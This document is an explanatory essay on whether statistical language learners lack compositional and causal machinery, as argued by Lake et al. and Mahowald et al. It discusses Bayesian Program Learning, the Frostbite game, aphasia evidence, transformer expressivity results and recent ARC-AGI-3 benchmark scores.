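# Compositional and causal limits of statistical language learners, as argued by Lake et al. and Mahowald et al.

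## What is claimed about statistical language learners

A statistical language learner is a computer system that learns from regularities in text, mainly by predicting what comes next. The best-known examples are large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some cognitive scientists argue that a system can learn the structure of a language this way, and much of the structure of the world that people write about, but still lack the mechanisms to recombine that structure, reason with it, and work out what would happen if part of it changed.

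The argument usually draws on two papers. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues asked what the neural networks of the time lacked compared with people. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (preprint 2023, published 2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues asked which parts of human language ability LLMs had acquired. Their conclusion was more cautious than many people who cite them suggest.

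### How the systems work

An LLM takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To adapt an example from Mahowald and colleagues, after "The keys to the old cabinet" a good predictor gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are numerical weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For a text w₁, …, wₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, put the amount of training text at trillions of tokens, compared with an estimated 10 to 100 million words for a human learner. The training objective has no term for grammar, truth or cause, so whatever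 a model learns about these from prediction, it learns because they help to predict text.

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Within each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions. For every position, the network computes a "query" vector and takes its dot product with the "key" vectors of that position and all earlier ones. It converts these dot products into weights that add up to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the "value" vectors. Information about the word "keys" can therefore reach the position where the verb is due. Another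 step in the layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The model produces the next token from the final vector at the last position, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict text. The result, called a base model, continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Later phases, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes two common ones: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which a program or a learned grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

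A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. At first, users got one by asking for it. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write such steps without being asked. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the full training of a family of models whose developers released every stage: a base model, fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning, preference training, and finally reinforcement learning. In tool use, the model also writes a command, such as a search query or a few lines of code, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the model's input.

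### Detecting structure and operating on it

Critics say that statistical language learners lack compositionality, systematicity and causal models. Lake and colleagues define compositionality as the construction of new representations by combining simpler elements. Someone who knows wheels, platforms and handlebars, for example, can form the idea of a scooter on first seeing one. Systematicity means that anyone who can handle one combination can also handle its rearrangements. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a person who understands "dogs chase cats" and therefore also understands "cats chase dogs". They trace the argument to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held in 1988 that neural networks lacked systematicity and were therefore poor models of the mind. A causal model represents what produces what, so it can be used to answer questions about interventions and about what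 would have happened otherwise. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain.

An invented sentence illustrates the dispute: "The red key opens the chest, the chest holds the blue key, and the blue key opens the door." Detecting its structure means recognizing that "the chest" is the subject of "holds", that each clause after the first begins with the object of the previous one, and that the whole describes a chain of locks like those in adventure games. A system that detected only this could still continue the text very plausibly.

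Operating on the structure means doing something to it and getting the right result. One can trace the chain backwards and find that opening the door starts with the red key. One can swap the two colours throughout, so that the blue key comes first. Or one can change a single fact and work out what follows. If the blue key hangs on a wall instead of lying in the chest, nobody needs the red key or the chest to get through the door.

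A correct answer does not by itself show that a system performed the operation. The web has many puzzles about keys, and a model might output "the red key" because the key a puzzle mentions first is usually the one to start with. The altered versions are more informative if the alterations are not common in the training text.

Mahowald and colleagues report that language models of the time were sensitive to the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" and could tell proper uses of the construction from faulty ones. But the models could fail to infer from such a sentence that if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too. This result concerns particular models and one construction, so it doesn't establish what later models can do.

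### The two papers and three strengths of the claim

Lake and colleagues wrote before the transformer existed. They discussed convolutional networks, which classify images, and the deep Q-network, which learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels and the score. Their central contrast is between recognising patterns and building models of the world that explain and support planning. They acknowledged that they had said little about language, so applying their argument to LLMs extends it. In 2025, Lake wrote with Griffiths and colleagues that a gap in compositionality between neural networks and people remains but is smaller than ever before.

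Mahowald and colleagues wrote about LLMs, chiefly GPT-2 to GPT-4, before developers released reasoning models. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the use of language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, world knowledge, the tracking of situations and social understanding. They found that in English the models' formal competence was close to human level and their functional competence was patchy. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, is an author of both papers.

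Readers have drawn claims of quite different strength from these papers. The strong version is that statistical learners cannot acquire the machinery at all, however much text they train on. A single trained system that demonstrably had the machinery would refute it. The closest statement in either paper is a hedged passage where Lake and colleagues consider building human-like representations from scratch by gradient descent in a fixed network, and say that this "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". They also expected future networks to look very different and thought that these might well come to include causal reasoning.

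The middle form of the claim is that prediction alone does not supply the machinery, but that other training, another architecture or added components might. Mahowald and colleagues take this position. They write that the prediction objective "alone appears insufficient" for functional competence, but deny that such competence is out of reach for language-based models. Testing this claim requires comparing a model before and after the change, so a good score from a finished commercial product is poor evidence either way.

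The weak form of the claim is that the systems solve problems differently from people. Lake and colleagues write in their introduction that this may be so. Two systems can reach the same answers by different methods, so a perfect score would not rule this form out. The evidence for it has to come from other measures, such as how much experience a learner needs and which mistakes it makes. The comparison also needs an accurate account of how people reason. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people are not fully systematic either, since both people and LLMs let what they know about the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid.

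### Why it matters which system is on test

"Language model" can refer to a base model, a post-trained assistant, a model that writes out its steps, or a model with tools, and a result about one may not hold for the others. Mahowald and colleagues raise this problem for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. They note that reports of theory of mind in LLMs often concern models with additional training rather than base models.

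Part of the difference that written-out steps make has been proved mathematically. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it allows only a fixed number of successive stages of computation, however long the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results showing that, at realistic numerical precision, transformers without a chain of thought can recognise only languages in the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. Theorists believe that this class is much smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but the question was still open as of August 2026.

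Writing out intermediate steps lifts the restriction because each new token feeds back into the input and serves as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the gain depends on the number of steps. For an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. A number proportional to n is enough to recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. With polynomially many steps, and a slight change to the standard architecture, transformers recognise exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. These results concern what some setting of the weights could compute, not whether training on text ever finds such a setting,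 so they remove one possible argument for the strong form but do not affect the middle form.

Post-training can change how a model uses information it already has. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether statements with and without negation were true. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, classified the statements as true or false at or near the maximum possible accuracy in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. Their answers alone would have suggested that the base models could not represent the truth of a negated statement. But when the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, post-training on average made their answers less sensitive to the difference.

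The content of post-training also matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their small models on single operations on a data structure, such as inserting a 4 into the list [1, 2, 3], and another, for the same number of steps, on sequences in which each operation works on the result of the previous one. Training on single operations carried over poorly to sequences, whereas training on sequences largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. In the hardest tasks, where separate branches of a computation must rejoin, the version trained on single operations remained almost perfect on the parts, but its performance on the full problems soon fell to nearly zero as they grew.

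*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a related limit. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain algebraic sub-problems from two to between three and five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the sub-problems one at a time. This conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had, and researchers do not yet know why the results differ.

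Tools make it less clear what counts as the learner. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the software around a model that controls what text each call to the model receives. In the harness that worked best, a long document stays outside the model's input, and the model writes code that cuts it into pieces and passes them to new model calls. The researchers trained an open model only on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks, but less of the improvement carried over to the long ones. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that, within the harness, each call remains familiar to the model even when the task as a whole does not.

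It is debatable whether the network or the whole system has learned to compose here. The network learned to write the program that divides up the work, but the program keeps track of the pieces and the intermediate results. Mahowald and colleagues had suggested coupling language models with separate reasoning modules, so this kind of success is consistent with the middle form of the claim. It counts against the strong form only if that form applies to the whole system and not just the network.

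## Lake et al. on learning as model building

Lake and colleagues contrast two accounts of learning. In pattern recognition, a learner finds features of its input that predict something useful, such as the label of an image or the reward for a move. In model building, the learner builds a representation of how some part of the world works and uses it to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. Both can yield good predictions, but a model makes it easier to answer new questions. For example, a network trained to predict whether a tower of blocks will fall needs new training to predict what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together, while a learner with a model of blocks and gravity can change one setting in the model and run it again.

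Lake et al. start by observing that people can learn a new concept from one or a few examples and then use it in ways that nobody taught them. These inferences go well beyond the data, so they must also draw on prior knowledge. Lake et al. use developmental psychology to describe this knowledge as causal models of objects and agents, made of reusable parts. The neural networks of 2016 mostly lacked such models and needed far more examples than people do, so they conclude that machines would learn more like people if they had them. It is hard to dispute that people rely on some prior knowledge, because a learner with no prior preferences has no reason to generalise one way rather than another. Most of the later disagreement is about whether this knowledge takes the form Lake et al. describe, which is an empirical question.

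### The ingredients

Intuitive physics is one of two ingredients that Lake and colleagues call "start-up software", meaning abilities present early in childhood. By about two months, infants expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths, to hold together and not to pass through each other. Lake and colleagues favour the hypothesis that people have something like the physics engine of a video game, a rough simulator of objects and forces. Such a simulator closely fits adults' judgements about whether a wooden tower will topple. They compare this with PhysNet, a convolutional network that Facebook researchers trained on the same kind of problem. PhysNet matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on synthetic images, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn one judgement about towers of two to four blocks.

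The other is intuitive psychology. Suppose agent A moves towards a box and agent B gets in the way. A learner could store the rule that any agent who blocks another is bad. The rule fails if A is a known villain, or if the box holds something harmful that A doesn't know about, and each case needs another exception. A model in which agents have goals and beliefs, and choose efficient ways to reach their goals, covers all these cases if the learner changes A's goals or beliefs in the model.

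The remaining three ingredients concern how people build new models quickly. Compositionality supplies the parts of a new concept, and causality restricts how they may go together. Lake and colleagues distinguish generative models, which can produce data such as images of digits, from causal ones, whose steps also resemble the process that produces the data in the world. For example, a network may generate convincing handwriting even though nothing in it corresponds to a pen. Learning-to-learn, a term the psychologist Harry Harlow introduced in 1949, means that experience with earlier tasks speeds up learning on later ones.

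Lake and colleagues expect the largest gains from combining compositionality, causality and learning-to-learn, though they also describe gains from single ingredients. Without causal relations, parts can be combined in too many ways. They show captions from a 2015 network, which often named the right objects in a photograph but missed the forces acting on them or what the people were doing and why. Learning-to-learn depends on what a learner can carry over from earlier tasks. Someone who sees a new kind of vehicle can reuse concepts such as wheels, motors and "powered by", while a network that has learned only visual features has less to reuse. They therefore doubt that training ordinary networks on many related tasks would be enough.

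This account still includes pattern recognition, because searching through rich models is slow, while people understand a scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest that networks could learn to guess the results of such a search, and that habits could replace planning in familiar situations.

### Bayesian Program Learning

Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had already built Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a system with three of the ingredients, and published it in *Science* in 2015. BPL learns handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets and represents each one as a small program for drawing it.

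The program has several levels. At the bottom is a library of primitive pen movements. The model combines these into sub-parts and the sub-parts into parts, which are whole strokes. Relations then specify how the strokes connect, for example that the second begins where the first ends. The result is a program ψ for a type of character. Running ψ produces a particular drawing θ, a little different each time, and a last step turns the drawing into a black-and-white image I. In simplified form, the model assigns these the joint probability

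P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(I | θ).

To learn a character from one image, the algorithm searches for a program and a drawing that make this product large. For example, a plain cross could be made from two straight strokes, four short strokes that meet in the middle, or two bent strokes that touch at their corners. All three fit the image, so P(I | θ) is similar for each. But P(ψ) is higher for strokes and relations that are common in alphabets the model already knows, which would favour the two straight strokes. To classify a second image, the algorithm computes how probable the image is if the same program drew it. To produce new examples, it runs the program again.

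One image cannot show how much a character may vary from writer to writer. BPL learns both this variation and its library of movements beforehand, from a background set of other alphabets.

The main test showed people and models one new character and asked them to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People made errors in at most 4.5% of trials. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports the error rates for three models given in the table. The prototypical network, a 2017 design, trains directly on many small problems of this form.

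| Model | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

The column for five alphabets matters most to the argument, because most people know only one or a few. The often-cited comparison of 23% error for convolutional networks with 4% for people comes from this column. BPL also drew new examples of characters, and judges who tried to pick out the machine's drawings were right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than guessing. BPL was less convincing at dividing a character into strokes, where the judges were right 59% of the time.

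BPL's advantage has two sources that the comparison doesn't separate. Its designers built in the fact that characters consist of pen strokes and trained it on recordings of people drawing, whereas the networks saw only finished images. The experiment shows that a causal, compositional learner can match people from one example, but not whether a network with the same recordings would have come closer. Lake and colleagues also list things BPL could not do, such as infer from several examples that the bar across a 7 is optional.

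### Frostbite

The second challenge is a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping onto moving ice floes. A floe adds a piece to the igloo only while it is white, and the player must reach the finished igloo before time runs out. Lake and colleagues chose the game because the deep Q-network (DQN) had particular trouble with it, although the network had reached human level or better on 29 of the 49 games it played.

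The DQN learned Frostbite from 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, while the professional gamer it competed with had practised for about two hours. The network achieved less than 10% of the professional's score. Later variants, which used stored experience better and shared parameters more efficiently, reached 83% and 96%, so the gap in final scores had nearly closed by 2016. But they still learned much more slowly than the professional. The first variant reached only 46% after 231 hours, and it was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

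The human data in this comparison are limited. Ullman and Tenenbaum, two of the paper's own authors, each watched about two minutes of expert play online and then played for up to 20 minutes. Their best single sessions scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, while the professional averaged 4,335 over 30 sessions. The paper presents the experiment as informal. Still, correcting for these weaknesses could not plausibly close the gap between a few minutes of human play and hundreds of hours of machine training.

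Lake and colleagues then list other goals that a player could adopt on the spot. The player could try to get the lowest possible score, or come as close as possible to 1,000 points without going over. They could also try to beat a friend by a small margin to avoid embarrassing them, die as quickly as possible, touch every floe exactly once, or teach somebody else the game.

The list supports the argument because none of these goals changes the rules of the game. The DQN learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. Each value combines what the action does with how much the original goal rewards it, so the learned values don't carry over to a new goal. A planner that keeps its model of the game separate from the reward can replace the reward and plan again. Lake and colleagues "conjecture" that a competent player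 could switch goals with little or no further learning, but they did not run the altered games with either people or networks.

### What the paper leaves open

Lake et al. take no position on where the ingredients come from, although the word "ingredient" suggests something that engineers must put in by hand. Evolution may have supplied them, or children may learn them. Lake et al. claim only that the ingredients are in place and active by the time a person meets a new character or a new game.

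Lake et al. base their doubt about gradient descent in a fixed network on a comparison with evolution. They argue that evolution could build such knowledge because it varied the structure of brains as well as the strength of connections, over millions of years and with countless dead ends. Gradient descent adjusts only the weights inside a structure that a researcher has chosen. Researchers did change the architecture a year later, when they introduced the transformer. But a transformer's architecture also stays fixed during training, so what transformers have learned since is relevant to the doubt.

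Lake and colleagues say little about language, which they explain by the order of child development. Infants have intuitive physics and psychology before they speak, and words get their meaning partly from these. LLMs start with language instead. The paper gives some reason to think this might partly work, since Lake and colleagues also hold that language lets older children reason about far more than they can see, and lets people learn new concepts by relating them to old ones.

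### Objections

A reviewer of an early draft complained that it was unfair to compare people with the DQN on Frostbite. A person learning the game has years of experience with objects, goals and other games, while the DQN starts from nothing, so the reviewer argued that the two are solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said the reviewer had restated their own point that people never start from scratch and that the problem is to explain what they bring with them.

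The reply is fair, but if we accept it, the numbers show only that one learner started with more knowledge, not that it had a better learning algorithm. The reply also suggests testing how fast a network learns something new after it has had rich experience. The best attempt that Lake and colleagues could cite was Actor-mimic, a network that learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks for about 18.5 hours each. It could then reach a score on a new game in one or two million frames that had taken an untrained network four or five million. Lake and colleagues estimated anecdotally that people needed a few minutes.

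*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2017 with commentaries from other researchers. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted the list of ingredients, including the need for internal models. But they wanted agents to learn those models with as little hand engineering as possible, because most real domains have no ready-made formal model to build in. Steven Hansen, Andrew Lampinen, Gaurav Suri and James McClelland saw drawbacks in committing to compositional representations at all, and argued that the ability to build on earlier knowledge could arise through learning in deep networks. In their response, Lake and colleagues linked the disagreement to old debates over nature and nurture and over symbols, and looked for ways to move past them.

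The two sides disagree about whether designers have to build the structure into the model. The results with five alphabets favoured building it in, because BPL's error rate hardly rose when its background training shrank, while the prototypical network's more than doubled. In their 2019 report, Lake and colleagues called BPL's assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from limited background experience. That is a weak argument against a learner whose background experience is nearly unlimited.

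### Characters after 2016

The 2019 report reviewed three years of work on Omniglot, the set of characters from 50 alphabets on which BPL had been tested. The challenge had five parts: recognising a new character, dividing it into strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing characters in the style of an alphabet, and inventing them freely. Most researchers had worked on recognition alone, and many used an easier version of the task, in which the candidates came from different alphabets and rotated copies quadrupled the number of background characters to 4,800. Prototypical networks had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version and 13.7% on the original.

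One network did beat people on candidates from the same alphabet, with 1.5% errors, after training on rotated and distorted copies of characters. Without those copies, the lowest error rate was 7.3%, from a network with an explicitly compositional design. Networks could also draw new examples, but some networks' drawings varied too much and others' too little, and nobody had asked judges to evaluate them. No new system had attempted all five tasks.

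Lake and colleagues concluded that the challenge remained far from solved. They had devised both the benchmark and the system that did best on it, and their criteria reflect an interest in human-like learning from human-like amounts of data. A network that recognises characters better than people do after seeing thousands of extra characters fails that standard, but it does show that networks can learn the ability.

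### Learning an unfamiliar game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built the kind of game player that the Frostbite discussion calls for. Tenenbaum and Gershman were among them. Their agent, EMPA, describes a game by a theory θ, which lists the types of object, what happens when two of them touch, and how one wins or loses. After seeing the states s and taking the actions a, it scores each theory by Bayes' rule:

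p(θ | s₀:ₜ, a₀:ₜ₋₁) ∝ p(s₀:ₜ | θ, a₀:ₜ₋₁) · p(θ).

EMPA then plans by simulating the most probable theory. When the rules are uncertain, it makes plans solely to bring together two kinds of object it has not yet seen touch.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. In one, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key that unlocks the exit. EMPA solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. An improved DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and never solved the rest. The researchers measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. On this measure, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, while the DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67. Versions of EMPA that explored at random failed badly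 on games that give no reward until after a long sequence of moves.

EMPA had a great deal of help. It received a symbolic list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it expressed its theories in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, which was made for games of this type. Tsividis and colleagues used the DQN to estimate how much built-in knowledge could help, and they say they did not intend it as a serious rival.

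Networks that learned their own models also improved. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its moves in a game and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its mean and median scores across 26 Atari games were above the human reference level, though results still varied widely between games. EfficientZero closed much of the gap with humans in learning speed on Atari without a hand-written theory of objects.

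The closest current equivalent of the Frostbite test is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March 2026. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games avoid language and cultural knowledge and assume only "core knowledge", the same early notions of objects, space and agents that Lake and colleagues call start-up software. People can solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March.

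The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so trying everything is a poor strategy. ARC Prize, which runs the test, at first used the second-best human player's action count as the baseline for each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave too much weight to lucky runs. The baseline is now the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, drawn from a pool of about 500 members of the public.

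Scores then rose quickly. In July, The Decoder reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, up from the previous record of 7.8%. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one configuration, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

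These figures depend on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, the best result in that harness.

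The dispute over which score to believe began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the software with the near-perfect result. The Provider Adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games. It lets the model remember what it has worked out, which the people who set the baseline could also do. The lower scores do show that the models are poor at choosing which of their conclusions to write down.

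GPT-6 Astra's notes look much like model building. ARC Prize found that it reduced the games to logical rules and invented a shorthand for objects, positions and plans. One note is, in effect, a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, shorten another to 2, and then bring the first back to 1. In a separate trial, it could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. EMPA follows a similar cycle, but its designers supplied the language for its theories.

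Some entrants design this cycle into the harness. One agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* must show that a proposed rule fits everything recorded so far before it can use a move on it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and keeps files of what it has confirmed and ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. People supply part of the method of inquiry in such systems, while the model comes up with the theories of each game.

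The objection about prior experience suggested a test of Lake and colleagues' argument, and these results provide it. A network with enormous prior experience can now learn some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, although nobody built a physics engine or a theory of agents into it. This is strong evidence against the claim that such networks can never acquire that machinery. It doesn't settle whether text prediction alone would have been enough, because the models also went through extensive post-training, and scores rose from below 1% to 100% in only eight months.

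It also doesn't mean that the models learn as people do. The move counts exclude the trillions of tokens of earlier training and the computation during play. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while a human participant cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also points out that its games are deterministic, have fixed goals and are far simpler than the real world. Because the goals are fixed, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test one part of the Frostbite challenge. Players have to discover what counts as winning, but they never have to lose on purpose, win by a narrow margin or teach the game to a friend.

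## Mahowald et al. on the difference between language and thought

Mahowald and colleagues start with language, which Lake and colleagues mostly left aside. Until recently only people could speak fluently, so fluent speech was good evidence of a mind that could reason. Alan Turing relied on this in 1950 when he proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence. Mahowald and colleagues argue that associating language with thought now misleads people in two ways. Some conclude that a system good at language must be good at thinking, a mistake people made even about Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Others conclude that a system bad at thinking must be a bad model of language, so they treat a failure in arithmetic as evidence against its knowledge of grammar.

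These two inferences are contrapositives, so they are logically equivalent, and a single example of something that handles language well but reasons badly would refute both. Mahowald and colleagues discuss neuroscience at length in a paper about language models because they think the human brain's language areas are such an example. These areas process language but cannot do arithmetic or solve logical problems.

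### Formal and functional competence

Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of a language right. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be a word but "bnick" could not. They also know how to build new words from parts, which words fit which slots in a sentence, and how words combine into sentences. This knowledge includes many oddities, such as that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful 5 days in New York" is fine.

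Functional linguistic competence means using language to get things done, and it depends on abilities that also work without language. One of the paper's examples is "You're 15, you can't go to a bar." Formal competence is enough to form this sentence. To have a reason for saying it, the speaker must also know that bars have an age limit and work out that 15 is below it.

Mahowald and colleagues say a model has competence when it does well on suitable tests. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have often used the word differently, contrasting competence, what a speaker knows, with performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Mahowald and colleagues don't use the word this way because they think the two are hard to separate in both people and models.

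### The evidence from the brain

Researchers typically find a person's language network by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. They respond to speech, writing and signing, and to word meanings as well as grammar. According to Mahowald and colleagues, these areas do not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. Logic, mathematics and code engage a different set of areas, the multiple demand network, even when the problem is stated in words.

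Imaging shows which brain areas are active during a task, but not whether the task needs them. For evidence of need, Mahowald and colleagues turn to people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can go on speaking while they lose knowledge of the world, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange, and this loss appears even when they are tested with pictures.

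Ivanova, one of the paper's lead authors, and other colleagues had earlier examined two people with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Strokes had destroyed much of the left side of their brains around the language areas. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and in writing S.A. named 24 of 60 and P.R. only 2. The study concluded that the language network takes part when people make sense of pictured events, but that they can do so without it.

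Not all patient studies agree. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* searched large sets of patient data for anyone with a severe loss of comprehension but intact reasoning. In one test, patients had to work out the rule for sorting a deck of cards. Overall, 70% of patients found at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe language impairment did. Many patients whose main difficulty was grammar did well, so the researchers accepted that reasoning is independent of grammar, but not that it is independent of language as a whole.

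A large stroke can damage neighbouring reasoning areas too, so a group of patients with poor language and poor reasoning is weaker evidence than one person who reasons well despite poor language. But S.A. and P.R. don't fully answer the objection, because both still did well at matching words to pictures. The case for separating language from thought is therefore stronger for grammar than for word meaning, which Mahowald and colleagues also count as formal competence. Kean and colleagues have since found evidence from aphasia that logical reasoning does not depend on natural language, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

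### What the models had learned about language

A language model can give a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one because its words are rarer. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, give an example from GPT-2, a model from 2019. It gives "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵ and the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 2⁻⁴⁹, which is about 64 times higher. Researchers therefore test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which differ only in the feature under test, such as "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability in all but a few such cases, while people produce the right form about 85% of the time.

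Subject-verb agreement over a distance matters because simpler statistical models cannot handle it. A model that counts pairs of adjacent words can learn that "keys are" is more common than "keys is". In "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", six words come between the subject and the verb, so the learner needs something like the notion of a subject. Mahowald and colleagues also cite tests in which models chose the right verb in nonsense sentences like "colorless green ideas" too, where the meanings of the words don't help.

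The benchmark BLiMP contains minimal pairs for many features of English grammar. A model trained on about as many words as a child might hear scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. This partly answers the objection that LLMs learn grammar only because they see far more text than any child. The score calls for some caution, though, because a model that merely counts short word sequences does fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, as Futrell and Mahowald note.

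Models' success with rare constructions is harder to explain by counting. They showed some sensitivity to the English pattern in "Surprising though I know it may be", although a corpus of seven billion sentences contained only 58 examples. They treated other, equally rare patterns as wrong, so they were not accepting just any rare string. Mahowald and colleagues conclude from results like these that models' formal competence in English is close to human level. They are less confident about languages with little text online.

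Mahowald et al. count compositional semantics, the construction of a sentence's meaning from its words and their arrangement, as part of formal competence, as well as grammar, because the language network responds to it. Telling "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs" is therefore a formal skill, and they say models do well at those. Critics who doubt that neural networks can compose meanings often cite the paper's criticisms of models, but Mahowald et al. disagree with them on this point. However, most of the evidence they review concerns syntax, so their evidence that models grasp composed meaning is weaker.

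### "The better the syntax, the better the semantics"

This sentence tests both kinds of competence. Its form is unusual because "the" comes before a comparative and neither half needs a verb. It means that, of any two cases, the one with better syntax also has better semantics. Inferring better semantics from better syntax therefore takes one step and no outside knowledge.

In a 2022 study, Weissweiler and colleagues found that models handled the form but could miss the inference. Mahowald and colleagues say the result "nicely illustrates" their distinction, and it is their clearest case of a system that recognises a structure but cannot use it. A model could learn the pattern from word order alone, but drawing the conclusion requires applying the rule to a new fact.

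Yet the example is hard to classify in their own scheme. If a person learning English could not infer "the semantics is better" from this sentence, a teacher would probably say that the learner did not know what the construction means. Working out what a construction means is compositional semantics, which they class as part of formal competence. They could reply that knowing the meaning is different from reasoning with it, but the two are hard to separate in so short an inference. So the failure may show a gap between form and meaning within formal competence, as well as one between language and thought.

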